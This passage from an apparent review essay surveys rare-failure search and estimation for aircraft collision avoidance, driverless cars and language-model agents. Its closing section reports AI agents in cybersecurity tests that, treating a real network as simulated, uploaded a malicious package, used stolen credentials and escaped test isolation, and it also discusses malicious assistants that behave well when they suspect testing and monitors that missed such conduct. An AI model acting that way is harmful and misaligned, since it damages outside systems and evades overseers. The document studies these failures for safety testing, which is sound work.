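Other researchers have applied the estimation methods to air traffic. Henk Blom and colleagues used splitting to study free flight, a proposed system in which pilots, rather than controllers, keep aircraft apart. The levels in their method represent increasingly close and urgent conflicts between aircraft. Kim and Kochenderfer applied the cross-entropy method to aircraft collision risk in 2016. Lee and colleagues accept that this is more efficient than plain Monte Carlo, but object that it doesn't use the step-by-step structure of an encounter.

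Delecki and colleagues later developed a state-dependent proposal. On aircraft collision avoidance, plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 900,000 runs to match the accuracy the proposal reached with 50,000. This reduction is useful but modest compared with what is possible on the random walk, and it may not justify the extra work when the simulator is fast. Lincoln Laboratory, for example, simulated 75 million encounters in one of its comparisons of ACAS X and TCAS.

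### Standing in certification

On 20 September 2018, RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard for airborne collision avoidance. Lee and colleagues state that their results "contributed to the certification case". The paper on the differential search describes the method as one of the tools the FAA uses to validate the system's safety. Both statements come from the people who developed the search, several of whom worked on validating ACAS X, and neither specifies how much the results contributed.

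The search probably had a supporting role. RTCA saw collision rates from simulations of millions of encounters, which the search could not have replaced because it does not produce rates. Other teams used formal methods, which can prove that a model never fails or calculate exactly how often it does, but only for simplified models of aircraft and pilots. The search helped to explain the remaining risk. An authority that knows the rate of near mid-air collisions still needs to know whether they come from a correctable fault or from manoeuvres that no system could handle.

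*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* explains that final certification of flight management software follows DO-178C, an RTCA standard for airborne software, and relies on tests derived from the system's requirements. The paper recommends also using the search during development to find failures that those tests don't cover. The search isn't part of the certification evidence, but if it finds a failure, engineers can correct the software or add a requirement, which then gets its own certification test.

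Probability estimates could give these searches a larger role, but the methods are still at an early stage. In 2025, Lipkis and Agogino described their combination of a neural adversary and Markov chains as "a step toward generation of artifacts for system certification". They had tried it only on two simple simulated drones. Developers of systems based on ACAS X are also collecting evidence from test flights. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes flights under an FAA contract with a system that helps remote pilots of large uncrewed aircraft avoid other traffic. The flights are meant to support certification and technical standards.

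An authority can use a failure found by a search more easily than a search that finds nothing, because engineers can replay the failure and see that the software gave bad advice without having to trust the search method. The 82 two-aircraft starts from which the search found no failure with ACAS X are much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

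## The record in road vehicles

Like the aviation work, early searches for driving failures drew encounters from traffic models fitted to recordings. In 2016, Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to lane changes. They modelled how human drivers cut in front of another car, made dangerous cut-ins more common, and simulated how a car with automatic braking responded. Two years later, O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to test a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its camera images, on a simulated highway. Their search was 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

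Dense reinforcement learning (2023) trains the surrounding vehicles to provoke crashes. At most moments in ordinary traffic, nothing another driver could plausibly do would cause a crash, so the learner learns nothing useful from them. The method deletes these moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. Its developers tested a highly automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around the real car, and reported speed-ups of 10³ to 10⁵. Such figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures get rarer.

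### A crash rate for an open autopilot

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an outside body test driverless cars in two ways, without access to their software. A set of fixed exercises, much like a human driving test, checks basic skills. A *driving intelligence test* sends the car through simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate. They report the results in *Part II* (2026).

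The simulated traffic has to crash about as often as real traffic. A model fitted only to recorded driving won't do this reliably, because the recordings contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore add human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then scale the probability of each type of error to minimise

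Σ |R̂ₖ − Rₖ|,

where Rₖ is the recorded frequency of crash type k and R̂ₖ is the simulated one. Each round can at most halve or double a probability. They rerun the simulation after each round, because crash rates are proportional to error rates only over a small range.

The calibrated simulated traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records. Liu and colleagues present this as validation, but they had already tuned the model to crash statistics, so the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. It doesn't show whether the simulated drivers would react realistically to a driverless car that stops where no human driver would.

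To make crashes common, the test changes the behaviour of one vehicle at a time. For each surrounding vehicle and each manoeuvre u that it could make in the current state s, the program calculates

V(u) = p(u | s) · P(crash | s, u).

The program scores each manoeuvre another vehicle could make by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. It selects the vehicle with the highest total score as the attacker and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other vehicles drive as usual. If no manoeuvre could lead to a crash, the program changes nothing.

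The importance weight of a run therefore depends only on the attacker's choices at critical moments. The thousands of unchanged decisions each contribute a factor of 1, which avoids much of the weight degeneracy that long drives would otherwise cause.

The weakness is in P(crash | s, u), which the program estimates from a model of human drivers because the tester doesn't know how the car under test will react. If the car has a fault that human drivers don't share, the program may rate a dangerous situation as harmless, and the test then does no better there than plain Monte Carlo. The attacker must keep some chance of driving naturally, or the test could miss such faults altogether. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's behaviour as a weighted average of natural and dangerous driving, but their printed formula leaves out the natural part and gives probabilities that add up to 3,000,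 presumably by mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Over about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The true rate could be higher, because they gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them.

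Autoware crashes too often to show how well the method finds rare failures. Plain Monte Carlo would produce a hundred of these crashes, enough to estimate their rate with a 10% error, in about 33,000 simulated miles. For a system as safe as human drivers, it would need 33 million miles.

The laps still revealed faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. Autoware also did not yield to aggressive drivers when it had right of way, which caused several crashes. It once stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. The Autoware manual already listed this limitation.

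### Basic skills and real cars

Autoware passed six of the 14 exercises: responding to a car cutting in, following another car, responding to a car drifting over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying traffic lights. One collision was enough to fail an exercise. The table shows the eight it failed, with three runs per case.

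| Exercise | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turns right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

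Li and colleagues object that most tests built around critical scenarios include situations no vehicle could handle, so even a good autopilot fails them. Liu and colleagues address this by leaving out cases that would require more braking than human drivers have been seen to use.

A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one. Liu and colleagues assign a confidence level to a pass by assuming that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Li and colleagues examined a related assumption, that an autopilot which passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots, and most weren't consistent enough to justify such assumptions.

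Two real cars also drove at Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both on low robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases. Even if these had been random draws, ten passes would only rule out failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and had several kinds of virtual crash, as in the simulation. In one, it had a green light and braked for a car running a red light, but still hit it. Liu and colleagues intended these drives only to show that the tests work with real cars.

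### A search on a commercial truck planner

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in a much more robust system, the planner of a commercial driverless truck. They worked with staff of Torc Robotics, which also supported the study. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The disturbance is random error in the truck's perception of the car's position, drawn anew at every time step.

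The errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. Assuming the formula is in metres, the error for a car 50 metres ahead has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road. Warner and colleagues chose this distribution as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, and did not measure any real sensor.

In plain runs, the commercial planner had no collisions, while the Intelligent Driver Model had collisions in 40.1% of runs. That model is a simple formula that earlier academic studies often used as the system under test. The table shows the results after each of the two searches had trained for 1,000 runs on the commercial planner.

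| | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | – | 2.3 cents | 52 cents |
| Computing cost per collision during training | – | 1.2 cents | 65 cents |
| Average log-density of collisions | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The costs include only the rent of a cloud processor, at $1.20 an hour. They exclude the tuning of adaptive stress testing, which tried 15 settings with 300 runs each. The tuning took 4,500 runs, more than four times as many as the main training, but at the same speed it would have cost only about $50. Without it, the search might have looked much weaker, because a learning rate that was too high or too low reduced collisions to 3% of runs.

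The collisions from diffusion sampling were far more likely than those from adaptive stress testing. The difference in average log-density corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹, though some of this may come from differences in run length, because log-density is summed over every time step up to the collision. Warner and colleagues found that the diffusion failures were about as likely as ordinary noise sequences. Collisions can still be rare, because very few sequences of that likelihood cause one.

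The adversary from adaptive stress testing also caused collisions in all 200 further runs, in which the car cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away. Warner and colleagues take this as evidence that the failure generalises. It may also mean that the position errors were too extreme for almost any planner to handle, in which case Christiano's oracle would not count the collisions as catastrophes.

However, a real sensor might produce such errors more often than the density implies. Independent noise rarely pushes the car's apparent position in the same direction for several seconds, but a misaligned sensor could do so continuously. Limiting the size of independent errors therefore does not limit the danger from a persistent one.

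### Avoidable collisions and recurring patterns

The 300 diffusion runs contained nine collisions and ten near-misses. For each collision, Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid it. In four collisions, this exceeded the truck's limit of 7 metres per second squared, so they classed these as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures.

The required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so an "unavoidable" collision might have been avoidable half a second earlier. The other car may have cut in too close, or the truck may have failed to brake while it still could. A tester could find out which by restarting the simulator a few seconds before impact and giving the planner the other car's true position. An earlier warning sign, a predicted collision within 1.5 seconds, appeared 2.24 seconds before impact on average.

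To summarise the failures for a reviewer, Warner and colleagues took 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They represented each collision as a list of position errors, along and across the road, at every time step, and used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation among these lists. They then sorted the patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

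A reviewer could then watch three replays instead of 300. But one trained adversary produced all 300 collisions, and Warner and colleagues note that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on a single pattern. The clusters may therefore reflect how this adversary causes collisions more than the range of ways the truck can fail. They also don't capture all the variation, since the first three patterns explain only 40% of it for errors along the road. The nine diffusion collisions were more likely and more diverse, but there are too few to group reliably.

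Warner and colleagues also conclude that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, because they vary more between failures. This doesn't follow, because an error that every collision requires would hardly vary, and they describe an error to the left as necessary for a collision.

The 94.6% and 3.1% measure how often each search succeeds, not the failure rate on the road. Both searches chose noise to cause collisions, and Warner and colleagues did not use importance weights to correct for this. Only the 2,000 plain runs followed the disturbance model. For those runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability per cut-in, with 95% confidence.

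Even this limit applies only to one scenario with assumed noise. Estimating a failure rate on the road would also require the frequency of such cut-ins, measured sensor errors, and similar results for every other situation the truck meets. If a truck met one such cut-in every 100 miles, a limit of 0.15% would still allow a collision every 67,000 miles.

### What one car maker uses

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a long-established car maker what they found difficult about testing and which research could help. The two questions rated most important were how to test an end-to-end system, in which a neural network does much of the work of turning sensor data into driving, and how to argue that the testing is complete. Song and colleagues selected 17 relevant papers from 1,389 search results and presented them to the practitioners.

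| Approach | Practitioners' view |
|---|---|
| Subset simulation with Markov chains | They already use similar techniques, but scenarios with many inputs are a problem |
| The hardest scenarios that a car can still handle | Highly valuable, because differences between software versions show most clearly there |
| Clothing patterns that hide a pedestrian from the car | Highly relevant, because they have seen clothing colours cause similar problems |
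| Evolutionary search for traffic violations | Promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings that they can't freely change |
| Reinforcement learning that tries to break requirements | Hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Small changes to the pixels of camera images | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record them |
| Generated video from several cameras | Promising, but too complex to add easily to their tools |

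Most searches in this field need traffic that they can change and that reacts to the car under test. Recorded drives don't provide this, because the other vehicles follow their original paths whatever the car does. The practitioners are working towards such traffic by controlling the other vehicles with reinforcement learning.

They also doubted that published scenarios with a few inputs would represent real traffic, and wanted a common framework for comparing methods. Only one of the 17 papers addressed completeness. They thought that paper was highly relevant, but it gave them neither a coverage target nor an agreed way to measure coverage.

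This evidence comes from a single company and is based on first impressions in a workshop. It shows that subset simulation has reached industry, but not what the method has found there. None of the 17 papers was about adaptive stress testing, so the practitioners' opinion of that method is unknown.

### Failures first met on the road

Waymo's robotaxis have a much better safety record than Autoware had in simulation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

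NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's own account of the first incidents. In six separate events in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

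Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, but had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem. The company says none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

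At half a million rides a week, eight incidents in about five weeks is one per 330,000 rides, though the rate per freeway ride must be higher. But the incidents came in clusters. Seven cars failed on one day in May, and three entered the same closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Once a car reached one of these closures, its state risk was probably high, so a few simulated runs from there might have revealed the problem.

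It is not publicly known whether Waymo ran such simulations. The recall report doesn't mention simulation or describe how the company tested the June update. If it did run them, perhaps no simulated closure had the same arrangement of cones, or the cars passed because the simulation left out whatever caused the failure on the road. By November, at least, Waymo knew about this type of failure, and its testing had not shown that the repair was incomplete.

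Many of the searches described so far would have missed these failures. A search that counts only collisions would classify a drive through an empty closed lane as safe. The disturbances also have to include road works, but Li and colleagues limit their tests to roads without temporary construction sites, and Warner and colleagues vary only the perceived position of one car. A search could find the planner's wrong priorities by varying closures and nearby hazards together, but finding the failure to recognise cones would also require realistic sensor data.

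NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another example, in which Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Either situation would be easy to write a test for once someone had thought of it.

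### What regulators and standards ask for

The technical standards cover different risks. As Liu and colleagues describe them, ISO 26262 covers hardware and software malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO 34502 provides a framework for using scenarios to test for such weaknesses, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 gives methods for assessing a *safety case*, which is the developer's argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

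The closed-lane incidents seem to fall under ISO 21448, because Waymo's account describes wrong priorities and missed construction zones rather than broken equipment. Evidence about such weaknesses from rare-failure search could form part of a safety case under UL 4600. Liu and colleagues argue that existing standards focus too much on the vehicle's own functions and too little on its behaviour in traffic. They also want an independent estimate of the crash rate, and note that no systematic outside testing programme of this kind exists yet.

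In the Waymo cases, US authorities acted after failures on the road. Under federal rules, the company reported the defect and its remedy to NHTSA. California used its power over driverless permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo can return to the state's freeways once it shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

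The published condition doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to simulate about 3,000 independent closures, drawn in realistic proportions, without a car entering any of them. It could reserve some of the 24 events in the two recalls as test cases.

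## Rare failures of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model receives a task, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, processes the results, and continues until it determines that the task is finished. The model generates one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution it computes. A tester searching for such an agent's rare failures has to replace most parts of the search methods used for cars and aircraft.

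Equations of motion can't describe a company's email system, so testers replace the physics simulator with a *sandbox*, an isolated computer on which the agent runs real software, or with *emulated tools*, which return invented but plausible replies. A sandbox is more realistic, but emulated tools can do less damage. Another model, the judge, usually reads the transcript and assigns the danger score.

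Testers know one part of the disturbance model exactly, because the language model supplies the probability of every token it writes. They mostly have to guess the rest, such as what users will ask and what web pages will contain. Restarting a single response is easy because its complete state is the text so far. To restart an agent, testers must also save the files and running programs in the sandbox.

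### The case for estimating tail risk

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* returns to the problem in Christiano's essay. It imagines an AI engineering assistant M that suggests an action M(x) for each project description x. A *catastrophe detector* C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The detector is too expensive to check every suggestion after training, so the developers want to know

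P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from a chosen distribution D.

Developers normally look for inputs that cause a catastrophe and train the assistant on them. They may find none because such inputs are too rare, or because the assistant is malicious and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A malicious assistant would still occasionally mistake a test for real use. Even if these mistakes are too rare to sample, they make a catastrophe far more likely than with a harmless assistant. Developers could therefore tell the two apart with a rough estimate of that probability.

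The centre hopes to make such estimates from the network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes a failure. Suppose the detector responds only when an action is extreme in 20 ways, each caused by a feature that is active on one input in 100. The probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, but 1/100 if they always occur together. An accurate estimate therefore requires knowing how the features are related.

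One proposed method works layer by layer, modelling the distribution of *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. The centre itself considers this method fundamentally flawed. For example, a network might compute the same complicated yes/no function twice and check that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a model that no longer includes how the first answer was computed would estimate the chance of agreement as one half.

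No one knows how to build the detector either. The default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model that has more time and can question the assistant. If the assistant can identify catastrophic actions that the trusted model can never recognise, the estimate will miss them. The distribution D can also leave out the one input that would trigger a malicious assistant. The argument for looking beyond failing inputs is sound, but the centre acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

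### First estimates on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first comparison, on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were short strings of random tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The model always output its highest-scoring next token, so only the input was random, and "failure" meant that one particular token came out on top. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 65,536 model calls. They compared four estimators:

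- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one token at a time in a Markov chain that favours high target scores, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each recorded final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
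- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than always giving the same estimate. The importance sampling method that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that uses a Markov chain did best on the larger ones.

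The comparison's result depends on the scoring rule. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gives a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite penalty. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a tester with a real system wouldn't have.

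Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a penalty that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also added a form of subset simulation that moves through activations instead of text. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition performed better because it tends to overestimate. An overseer worried about catastrophes may prefer overestimates, but a method that only usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound.

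The new method samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and some of its estimates are far too low where that distribution has the wrong tail. The reference values are also uncertain because they come from 4.3 billion plain runs, in which a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times.

All of this work concerns single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study activations. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but we could easily estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambling as random.

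### Harmful responses to a fixed request

Later studies estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful response to a given request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled 10,000 random responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

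These figures rely on a judge model. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the tested model never did anything wrong. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge raises false alarms less often than that, at least for Olmo.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, then blend its token probabilities with the original's. After a set number of tokens, they sample from the original model alone, so that later tokens don't affect the importance weight. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched plain Monte Carlo's while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

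The blend limits weights less tightly than the defensive mixture in the crosswind example, which capped every weight at 10. Here the cap applies to each token. With equal shares of the two models, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the weight can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, after 100 blended tokens. The comparison leaves out requests for which none of 10,000 plain responses was harmful, so it is weak evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, although the method reports values as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

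Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of harm. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.19. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to partly written responses. At regular checkpoints, they sort the unfinished texts into groups and give each group about the same number of copies. Each group's total probability stays the same and is shared equally among its copies. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

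The test used a small story-writing model and a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each search used 14,336 samples. The table gives the standard deviation of a single estimate as a share of the true probability. The figures for plain Monte Carlo and for the efficiency of importance sampling were calculated from the published results.

| Method | Spread of estimates | Efficiency compared with plain Monte Carlo |
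|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 237% | 1 |
| Splitting on the model's internal state, then on the judge's score | 161% | 2.2 |
| Splitting on the judge's score throughout | 386% | 0.4 |
| Splitting on random groups | 565% | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling as in Angell and colleagues | 300% | 0.6 |

The judge's score is a bad guide early on because it measures how toxic the text already is, and a story's first words rarely indicate whether it will become toxic. The model's internal state carries some information about this, but the best version only halves the number of samples, and another version that used the internal state gave no improvement. The differences between methods are uncertain because they come from 40 repetitions on one prompt.

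Splitting has a clearer advantage when an overseer changes the definition of failure after seeing some results. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and re-estimated the probability from the existing samples. The true value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting's estimates were off by 1% to 14%, depending on the version. Two importance-sampling methods gave about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ because their proposal distributions had concentrated on outputs that met the old definition.

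A Markov chain can also explore complete texts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a finished story at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version so that extreme stories become more common. They study how hard the stories are to read, which is easier to measure than harm.

### Forecasting from the highest values

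Even a perfect estimate for each test request doesn't tell us what will happen over millions of others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the most dangerous requests in a small test. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Q(n) denotes the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest we would expect among n requests.

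The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n once n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. Along the line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If Q is 1 in 10,000 at n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 at n = 1,000, the factor is 0.75, and the forecast is about 1 in 180 for 10,000 requests and 1 in 49 for 100,000.

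Researchers tested whether Claude models would reveal specified information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler curve fitted to all the requests. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler curve.

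In a second test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 90,000 sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the ten highest values already belong to the tail that matters. If one request in a million triggers an unrelated fault, like the walk's stuck sensor, a thousand test requests will almost certainly contain no sign of it. The experiments extended the line by up to about three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would require extending it by six.

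Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to accurately forecast the worst case on "unseen" requests. However, they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, putting 30% in the test, so almost every unseen request was a rewording of one in the test.

### From single responses to agents

In principle, importance sampling extends to conversations and agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which a simulated user supplies the other side, and the weight is a product over all the model's turns. Long runs are difficult because small mismatches between the proposal and the failure distribution add up over thousands of tokens, as they do over the sensor noise of a long simulated drive.

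*ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models. It trains one model to write prompts that lead another to produce unsafe text and that a language model assigns high probability. This excludes gibberish, but high-probability text isn't necessarily what users will send. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an interrogator model that tries different strategies on an agent playing a role, and a separate judge that takes no part in the conversation. The design aims at "comprehensive coverage", but it covers only known strategies, not all of the agent's failure modes.

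### When a test reaches real systems

A search deliberately makes failures common, so it needs better containment than ordinary testing. Ten thousand plain runs of the walk contain about 0.01 catastrophes on average, while ten thousand runs with the odds swapped contain about 5,000. If a mistake connected the runs with swapped odds to a real system, the search would cause real harm.

Such a mistake allowed the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

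In July 2026, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

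Restarting also showed that a single safe ending is weak evidence of safety. Another model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Splitting relies on the same kind of restart, and here a few reruns were enough to reveal the danger.

The first review for incidents missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript per minute would have needed about 77 working years to read them all.

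A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A judge should therefore also check the agent's actions against independent records, such as the sandbox's network traffic.

Simulated tests are also less informative when an agent can recognise the simulation. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Both newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the result doesn't show whether they would hold back on a real network. More realistic sandboxes would give better evidence, but they would also give an agent less reason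 to believe that a real network is real.

Fixing the configuration would not prevent every incident. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Testers should therefore enforce isolation outside the agent's control, check it before each search, and have a monitor that can stop a run. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents.
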